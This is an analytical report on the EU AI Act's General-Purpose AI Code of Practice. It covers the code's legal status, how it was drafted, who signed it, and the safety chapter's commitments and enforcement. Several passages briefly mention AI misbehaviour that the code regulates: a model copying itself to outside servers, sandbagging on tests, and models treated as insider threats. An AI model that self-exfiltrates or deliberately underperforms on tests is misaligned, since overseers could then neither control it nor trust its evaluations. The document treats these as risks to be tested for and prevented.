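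The code should also be easier to revise. In its FAQ on signing the code, the European Commission promises a review at least every two years and allows for a streamlined procedure. However, an update does not automatically bind existing signatories. The AI Office sends them the new text and invites them to sign it, and they may withdraw from the code at any time.

### Four ways to show compliance

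A frontier company that has to comply with Articles 53 and 55 could in principle use any of four instruments, but only the code and the company's own methods are available today.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who approves it | What following it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard | A European standards organisation, at the Commission's request | The Commission, by citing it in the Official Journal | The provider has a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers |
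| Code of practice | Participants whom the AI Office brings together | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate, after hearing the AI Board | The provider can use it as evidence of compliance, without a presumption |
| Common rules | The Commission | The Commission, after a vote by a committee of member states | The provider has met the Commission's rules; Article 56 adds no presumption |
| The provider's own means | The provider | Nobody in advance; the Commission assesses them | Only as much as the provider's explanation and evidence can establish |

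Article 53(4), which covers all general-purpose models, and Article 55(2), which covers those with systemic risk, set out how the standard, the code and a provider's own means of compliance relate. The wording is almost identical in the European Commission's text of the first and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the second.

The difference between evidence and a presumption matters most in a dispute. The AI Office might, for example, doubt that a company has tested thoroughly enough whether its model can help someone plan a cyberattack. If the company had followed a cited standard on such tests, the office would bear the burden of proof. If it had followed the code instead, its test records would count as evidence in its favour, but the office could still conclude that the model needed more testing.

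A company that uses its own method must first explain why that method satisfies Article 55. Under common rules, the dispute would mainly be about whether the company had followed them. The Commission would set these rules in an implementing act, a binding legal act that it adopts under powers the law gives it, so a company would presumably have less room to argue for a different approach.

The Commission's enforcement policy makes the code more valuable than its legal status alone does. When it supervises signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep their commitments under the code, and it says they benefit from "increased trust". It may also take those commitments into account when setting a fine. A signatory that keeps its commitments may therefore be treated much like a firm with a presumption of conformity. But the presumption is a right under the Act, while the Commission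 could change its enforcement priorities without a change in the law.

The code is voluntary for companies, but those that do not sign it still have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these meet the law. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the code. Companies that do not sign may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

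Of the four instruments here, only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity. The Commission's FAQ calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", but Article 41 also attaches one to common specifications, which it allows the Commission to write for models as well as for high-risk systems. The Commission cannot yet write them for models, because it would first have to request a harmonised standard for models. Common specifications are separate from the common rules in Article 56.

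The Commission could have adopted common rules if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, but the experts finished theirs on 10 July. It can still adopt them if it finds the code inadequate. Because it must evaluate the code regularly, this could presumably happen years after a favourable first assessment, for instance if new models posed risks that the code did not address. Providers therefore have a reason to help keep the code up to date, since the Commission could otherwise write the rules itself.

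The Act is less clear about what happens to the code once a standard for models is published. Read literally, Article 53(4) ends the right to rely on a code as soon as "a harmonised standard" is published, even if that standard covers only one duty. The legislators can hardly have intended a standard on documentation to end reliance on the code's copyright measures. In recital 117 they tied the presumption of conformity to a standard that is both published and "assessed as suitable" by the AI Office, and Article 56 provides for adapting codes "in light of emerging standards". The sensible reading is that a standard would replace the code only for the duties it covers, but the Act does not state this.

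### How the 2026 amendments changed Article 56(6)

The original Article 56(6), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Digital Omnibus removed this power but kept the duty to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, which a different body now carries out.

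| | Original Article 56(6) | Amended Article 56(6) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the code | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Publication of the assessment | Required | Required |
| Approval by implementing act | Possible, with general validity across the EU | No longer possible |

The change of assessor affects the member states more than the Commission. The Act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so the Commission's role in the assessment is much the same as before. The Board used to make the assessment jointly with the AI Office and now gives an opinion. The Commission must take that opinion very seriously, but it makes the final decision.

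The Act never defined "general validity". The term may have meant only that an approved code was acceptable throughout the EU. It could also have meant that the code applied to every provider, whether or not it had signed, and that no other way of showing compliance was acceptable, which would have made a voluntary document close to law. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 53(4), which lets a provider that does not follow "an approved code of practice" use alternative means. The amendment makes the question irrelevant for future codes.

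In recital 41 of the amending law, the European Union's legislators wrote that the Commission should adopt harmonised conditions only "where strictly necessary". They considered approval by implementing act unnecessary for codes of practice, because these codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. They made the same change to the codes on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission can no longer give either kind of code extra legal weight, but it can still write binding common rules if a code is inadequate.

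The reasoning is sound if approval was only a formality, but weaker if general validity would have extended the code to companies that had not signed, because approval would then have had a considerable effect. The legislators did not discuss this possibility in the recital.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. On a strict reading, no new code could count as approved, and even companies that followed it would have to show alternative means of compliance. Recital 41 offers a better answer, that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" by the Commission. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and does not change its wording, and this one cites Article 54(2) where the legislators apparently meant Article 55(2). The problem is unlikely to affect signatories while the Commission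 accepts the code, but correcting one word in each article would have avoided it.

### The standard that the Commission has not requested

In October 2026, the Commission had still not requested a standard for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's researchers wrote that the Commission "instead points to" the code of practice.

Article 40 says the Commission must request standards covering the high-risk requirements "without undue delay" and, "as applicable", standards covering the duties for general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy. Whether the Commission is late in requesting standards for general-purpose models depends on what "as applicable" means. It could mean that the Commission may decide when such a standard is useful, which suits a law that created a code to fill the gap. It could also mean only that some requests will concern models and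 others will not, in which case the Commission has to make one at some point. The second reading is also reasonable, since a temporary solution makes little sense if nobody has to start on the permanent one.

In 2026 the legislators could have set a date for the Commission to request standards on models, but they did not. The further standards they told it to request are only for products covered by both the high-risk rules and another EU product law. One harmonised standard for high-risk systems was close to publication and the others were still in development, so the legislators may well have thought that CEN and CENELEC had enough to do.

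The Commission may have its own reasons to wait. A cited standard would shift the burden of proof onto the AI Office in disputes with the largest AI companies, and the Commission would have less control over the standard's text than it has over the code. The Commission has not given either reason, and the lack of settled practice would be enough to explain the wait.

Even after a quick decision, a standard would take years. At the pace of EN 18286, the quality management standard, a request issued in December 2026 would lead to a cited standard around the end of 2028 if work began immediately, or in spring 2030 if work began after the same delay as for EN 18286.

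## How the code was drafted and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice in just over nine months, drawing on comments from about 1,000 participants. The experts decided what went into the text, as the participants had no vote. They delivered it on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the Act's 2 May deadline and 23 days before the duties for model providers began to apply. The Commission now lists 21 signatories to the whole code. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has refused to sign at all.

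### Authors and participants

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) explained that the nine-month timeline required an "efficient and streamlined" process. Participants had to sign up by 25 August. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening on 30 September, including model developers, firms that build on their models, copyright holders, campaign groups and academics. They worked in four groups, covering transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical measures against it, and governance within companies.

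The AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to lead the groups and write the text. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and to balance gender and geography. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. All thirteen put their names to each draft, whereas CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's experts.

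In each round, the chairs published a draft that anyone could read, but only participants and official observers could comment on it through the survey. Participants could also speak at online meetings of their working group, where the chairs answered questions and ran polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs met separately with model providers, with the member states' representatives on the AI Board and with members of Parliament before rewriting the text.

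The dates in the table come from the European Commission's announcements, which run from *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

| Date | Step | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary | 427, in a consultation that closed that month |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354, due by 28 November |
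| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336, due by 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal date for the finished code | – |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | – |

The early rounds were hurried. The chairs had three weeks to deal with 354 submissions on the first draft, and they warned readers of the second draft that some passages might be unchanged only because nobody had worked on them yet. The third draft came out about three weeks late. The final text, which the Commission had originally expected in April, came out more than three months after comments closed.

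There was no vote on the code, so no group could block it the way the national standards bodies did when they rejected JTC 21's quality management draft. Participants who lost an argument could only try again in the next round. The chairs explained their main changes in notes to the second and third drafts, so outsiders could see which arguments had persuaded the chairs, but not which company had made each one. The final appendices on risks and outside evaluation have no such notes, and the most serious complaint about access concerned the last round.

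### Two disputes from draft to draft

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not list them. It also requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, without specifying who should do it. The table shows how the experts filled these gaps in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the third draft, and the Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter*. "CBRN" refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

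| Text | Risks every provider must assess | Outside assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts, with the conditions still open |
| Second draft | Cyberattacks, CBRN, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight (now including automated AI research) | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
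| Third draft | Cyberattacks, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Required, unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe |
| Final text | The same four | Required for model evaluations, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators |

#### Discrimination as a systemic risk

The dispute over risks was mostly about discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs gave the example of a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products. If hundreds of firms built CV-screening tools on one frontier model that ranked women lower, applicants to thousands of employers could face the same bias.

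In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", which also included privacy and child sexual abuse material. They explained that the compulsory list should contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They thought some of the risks they had left out were serious but better dealt with by other laws, including the AI Act's own rules on AI systems and the EU's data protection law.

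Civil society groups objected to the draft code. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs had read the Act too narrowly by requiring a cause-and-effect link between high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk. It pointed to recital 110, which names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in three of the four working groups, wrote that the draft requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

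The chairs had the better legal argument. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, and a recital cannot override an article. Discrimination does not depend on such capabilities, since a very simple program can also rank women lower. But the chairs' argument that other rules would deal with discrimination has weakened since the EU postponed the Act's rules for hiring tools.

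The final text keeps the four compulsory risks but is firmer about the others. A provider must now list further risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination and privacy, and then decide which of them its model poses. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured provisions on fundamental rights, and this may be one of them. It gives job applicants little certainty, because the provider makes the decision itself and one of the criteria is again whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Many providers could reasonably conclude that discrimination is not specific to those capabilities.

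#### When providers need outside evaluators

In the first draft, the chairs asked participants when independent assessment before release would be appropriate and when it would be unnecessary or counterproductive. The chairs reported in the second draft that the answers were divided. Providers argued that there were still few qualified evaluators, that outside assessments might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the requirement could turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory outside testing.

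The chairs first moved closer to the providers' position. The second draft limited outside assessment to two cases, and even then a provider could use its own staff if it had searched in good faith and found nobody suitable. The chairs also tried to ease fears of an approval system. Providers would not have to submit the results before release, and they could disagree with the evaluators as long as they recorded the disagreement.

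In the third draft, the chairs made independent external assessment the default for systemic risk as a whole, including model evaluations. Industry bodies responded that "serious issues remain" and singled out the external assessments as burdensome, according to *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The final text keeps external assessment as the default but requires it only for model evaluations.

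The final text has two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators. A provider does not need them for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier model. Among other things, the model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A provider is also exempt if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

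A frontier company whose new model is clearly better at biology than any earlier model therefore could not use the first exception for CBRN risks and would have to look for outside evaluators. This is much closer to what civil society wanted than the second draft was, although the second exception could matter a lot if evaluators remain scarce.

### Complaints about access and overreach

Model providers had more direct contact with the chairs than other participants. They attended the working groups like everyone else and also had their own workshops in each round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified this on the grounds that providers are the main addressees of the code. Discussions took place under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. To keep the process transparent, the AI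 Office promised all participants "high-level" minutes.

It makes sense to ask the companies that must carry out an evaluation whether it is feasible. But campaign groups could not tell from the minutes which company had asked for a change, and they had no equivalent series of meetings. By late March 2025 the providers were due to hold their fourth round of workshops, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on the drafting process. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on the models only in the third round, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

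The most serious complaint, about the final weeks of drafting, came from a group of members of Parliament including Benifei, Michael McNamara and Axel Voss. They wrote to the Commission that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they also objected to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk and to last-minute cuts to public transparency. If most providers did receive the draft, they had a chance to influence the text when others could no longer comment.

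The drafts partly support the complaint about transparency. The second draft required providers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed. In the third draft, the chairs limited this to cases where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, a change they said matched the Act better. In those cases a provider still had to publish the framework itself. Under the final text a summary is enough, and a provider doesn't have to publish even that if all its models count as similarly safe or safer.

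Two of the critics, Benifei and McNamara, who co-chair Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the finished code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. Benifei also argued that providers should be held to the text because they had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for ignoring it.

Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in a press release that the final version of the code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act's scope. He accepted that the safety measures were simpler than before but thought the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse.

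The chairs answered throughout that the Act's provisions were their main guide. They deleted some measures for this reason, including one in the second draft on documenting how many users a model has. They also shortened the safety part from 19 commitments in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, partly by merging commitments. In their closing statement, they wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

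The charge of overreach has some basis in the case of outside evaluators, because Article 55 does not mention them and the chairs relied on their own interpretation of recital 114. But overreach is less serious in a voluntary code than in a binding rule.

### The assessment of adequacy

The Commission and the AI Board confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. By then, model providers had had three weeks to study the final text, but their duties began to apply the next day.

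The review was not fully independent, because the AI Office had appointed the authors and organised the drafting, and the chairs had briefed the Board along the way. This made a rejection unlikely, but it also meant that the reviewers knew the text well enough to decide in three weeks. The Commission's review of harmonised standards is similar, in that colleagues of the final reviewers also advise on the drafts.

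### Signatories and refusals

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the official page on the code, lists these signatories:

- **Large American technology companies:** Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow
- **Other well-known model developers:** Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI
- **Other signatories:** AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

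The signatories include the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the code covers most of the leading Western models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers of openly available models, are not among them. The safety chapter is probably irrelevant to many of the 21 signatories, since the chairs wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk.

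An earlier copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories. Eight of those have since been removed, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, and AI Studio Delta has been added. The Commission does not explain the removals on its page. None of the eight is a well-known model developer, so they may have been removed because they were not providers of general-purpose models in the Act's sense. Their removal makes little difference to how much of the market the code covers.

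The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The AI Office supervises the signatories, and the taskforce gives them a regular channel to it that companies outside the code do not have in the same form.

xAI could sign one chapter because the code consists of three separate ones. The company announced its decision on X at the end of July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It thereby accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two that apply to every provider. Under the copyright chapter, for example, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data. xAI still has the Act's duties on transparency and copyright and must show by other means that it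 meets them.

Meta had refused to sign earlier, on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was finished. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The trade association also made the second objection. The first is less convincing as a reason not to sign, since a company outside the code has even less certainty about what would satisfy the AI Office. But signing would also have bound Meta to detailed commitments, some of which it believed the law did not require. Meta is still not on the Commission's list.

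## What the safety and security chapter requires and how it is supervised

The safety and security chapter of the code applies only to models with systemic risk. Its 40 pages turn the brief duties in Article 55 into ten commitments. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) splits these commitments into more detailed "measures" and adds appendices on risks, testing and security. The European Commission publishes the official copy of the chapter on its page about the code.

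The text sets stricter requirements for steps and timing than for results. The table lists its main deadlines. "Release" means that the company places the model on the EU market.

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve its safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Send the framework to the AI Office | Within five business days of approving it |
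| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Send the AI Office a report on the model | By release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
| Update the report on its most capable models | Every six months, with some exceptions |
| Report a serious incident | Two to 15 days after learning that its model was involved |
| Keep records | At least five years for incidents, and ten years after release for technical documentation |

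### The framework and the list of risks

Suppose the frontier company is training a new model that it wants to sell in the EU. Under Commitment 1 it needs a safety and security framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk in all its models. Among other things, the framework must set out:

- when the company will run quick tests during development, for instance each time it has used a certain amount of computing power
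- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it needs at each level of risk
- when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest level of risk its models have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to release a model, and how.

Under this commitment, a company might have to tell the regulator that it sees a 50% chance that within nine months it will train a model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. Companies do not usually give regulators forecasts of their own products' dangers.

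The company must record in its yearly review any cases where it did not follow its framework, and why. It must send the AI Office the updated framework, but does not automatically have to send the review that led to the update.

Commitment 2 requires signatories to identify risks. Each signatory decides for itself whether its model poses risks such as large-scale discrimination, but all must assess the four risks in the table. They must also write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. The scenarios here are illustrations and do not come from the chapter.

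| Risk | What it covers | A possible scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more harmful | A small group with little training uses the model to solve problems in making a weapon |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model copies itself to outside servers during a test |
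| Cyber offence | The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks | Criminals have the model find and exploit flaws in hospital software |
| Harmful manipulation | The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | A campaign has the model hold personalised conversations with millions of voters |

### Testing the model

Under Commitment 3, the company must gather general evidence on each risk, such as research papers and records of past incidents. It must then test the model, work out how the harm could happen, and estimate how likely and severe it would be. The estimate may be a number, a range, or a word such as "moderate".

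The rules for the tests themselves are stricter. The tests must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. In the Commission's requests to CEN and CENELEC, the same phrase means established good practice.

A low score on a test can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The company's testers must therefore match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. If a scenario involves experienced hackers, the testers need comparable tools and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They cannot stop just because the model refuses a few questions. They must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

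The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for most tests, so a company could argue that a particular test needs less time. The qualifications it lists for testers, such as a relevant PhD or three years of experience, are also examples.

In addition to its own staff, the company must have independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. An evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. An evaluation firm that earned nearly all its income from one developer would presumably fail this condition, but the chapter sets no maximum share. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on such questions and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators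 of General-Purpose AI models*.

Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if there is any. The company chooses the evaluators and decides how many are adequate. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This is valuable protection for researchers, who might otherwise risk a lawsuit or a blocked account for publishing unfavourable findings.

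### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 leaves the most important decision in the chapter, whether a risk is acceptable, to the company. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the new model has not reached. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to make this decision and why this approach is sound.

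For cyber offence, a company might define its tiers by the hardest target that the model can break into without help:

1. a computer with a publicly known flaw
2. the network of a small firm
3. the network of a well-defended bank.

A company might accept a model in the second tier if it monitors the model's users, but reject one in the third. A competitor might accept a model in the third tier as long as only vetted customers have access. Both could meet the commitment if they justified their choices, even if their models had identical test results.

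The company must also include a safety margin for things such as weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The margin must be "appropriate", but the chapter does not specify its size.

The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule also covers internal use, which matters because a developer may use a powerful model itself for months before selling it.

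A single limit for all companies would have been difficult to write. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A limit based on one company's test might be meaningless for another's. The drawback of having no common limit is that each company, while under commercial pressure, sets the limit meant to restrain it.

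Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies choose what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing without having to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her objection is too strong for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions. But it holds for the public, who see at most a summary. A common taxonomy would also help the office compare different companies' reasons.

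### Safeguards and security

Under Commitment 5, the company must adopt "appropriate" safety measures that hold up when people try to get around them. The chapter lists examples, none of them compulsory, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access gradually.

Commitment 6, on protecting the model from theft, is much more specific. At a minimum, the company must plan for dishonest insiders and for outside attackers who do not work for a state. The glossary describes these outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The company has to plan for state intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, but a leading developer would find it hard to argue that they won't.

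An appendix lists the security measures. For example, the company must encrypt stored copies of an unreleased model with at least 256-bit security, check at least every six months who has access to it, and run background checks on staff with access. The company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

The chapter also counts AI models as possible insiders. The company must use sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself elsewhere.

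A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than a free one. As open models improve, more models will be exempt.

### The report to the AI Office

Commitment 7 requires a model report, which brings the earlier steps together for the AI Office. The report must contain:

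- a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports by outside evaluators
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

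The office can use the random examples to check a company's interpretation of its test results. If the company reports that its model failed a hacking test, an official can see whether the model tried and failed or refused to answer. Five examples are too few to estimate how often either happened, but the office can ask for more.

The office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it has sent an interim version explaining why it is releasing the model. Customers could then be using the model for three weeks before the office receives the test results.

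The company must update the report when something materially undermines its argument, for example a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If a planned change to the model triggers an update, the company must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

### How Commitment 8 became a checklist

Commitment 8 begins with a general promise to define "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk at all levels of the company, which almost any company could claim to do. Measure 8.1 is more concrete. It names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure.

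| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks and responding to incidents | The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
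| Giving the board assurance that the system works | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, addresses how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

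The report uses the normal methods of legal interpretation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose of each rule, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for all three of the commitment's measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

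The rule on the chief risk officer shows why interpretation is necessary. Its wording bars the head of research from also being the chief risk officer, but does not settle whether the chief risk officer may report to the head of research. The rule is meant to have the work checked by someone who does not depend on its success, which is a strong argument against that reporting line. A company could turn that reasoning into a yes-or-no item on who decides the risk officer's pay and promotion.

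A checklist like this is easier to supervise than the original promise, because an official can compare it with an organisation chart. It is less useful for the other two measures, on sufficient resources and a "healthy risk culture". A company can have the right committees and still ignore their advice. The chapter suggests anonymous staff surveys as one indicator of culture.

The report's recommendations do not change what signatories agreed to. They could still influence a dispute if the report counts as AI Office guidance, since signatories accept that the chapter should be read in line with such guidance. The report came out more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after fines became possible, so companies had to design their first arrangements without it.

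### Incidents and records

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the wording that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes from Article 55. Commitment 9 turns this into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage
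- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports.

The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. To limit this problem, the chapter requires companies to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media.

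Under Commitment 10, the company must keep detailed records of how the model works, how it tested the model and which safeguards it used, and give them to the AI Office on request. It must also publish summaries of its framework and model reports if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### The year without fines

During the first year, before the Commission could enforce the duties, the AI Office collected information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risk, according to the European Commission. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative.

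The Signatory Taskforce is the permanent forum for such discussions. A document called the Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and list of members. If two companies disagree about, for example, what counts as a "minor" increase in capability, it is better for them to agree on an answer than for each to use its own. The taskforce also lets companies try to influence how their supervisor interprets the code. The taskforce cannot punish anyone, because the enforcement powers belong to the Commission.

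Older models have a later deadline, 2 August 2027 according to EUbusiness. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs used in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models. All three companies have since released more capable models, which do not get the extra time, so the later deadline now matters mainly for older products still in use.

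### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could pay up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

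The procedural rules took effect eight days after the powers did. The rules, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, set out how a company must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts to help it. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, a company can see the file and respond in writing to the preliminary findings.

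According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The chairs had recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel when they delivered the code.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for firms that build on a model. If the frontier company refused to explain its model's limits to the CV-screening firm, the firm could complain that the company had broken Article 53.

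Staffing may be the main constraint on supervision. In their July 2025 statement, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and the threshold has not changed since. A small team can read a few dozen model reports closely, but it cannot read hundreds and keep its assessment of each up to date.

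### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions closely match Commitments 3 and 6. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

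She said that not every provider received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Not receiving a request therefore does not mean that a company is doing better or worse than others. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it still does not answer.

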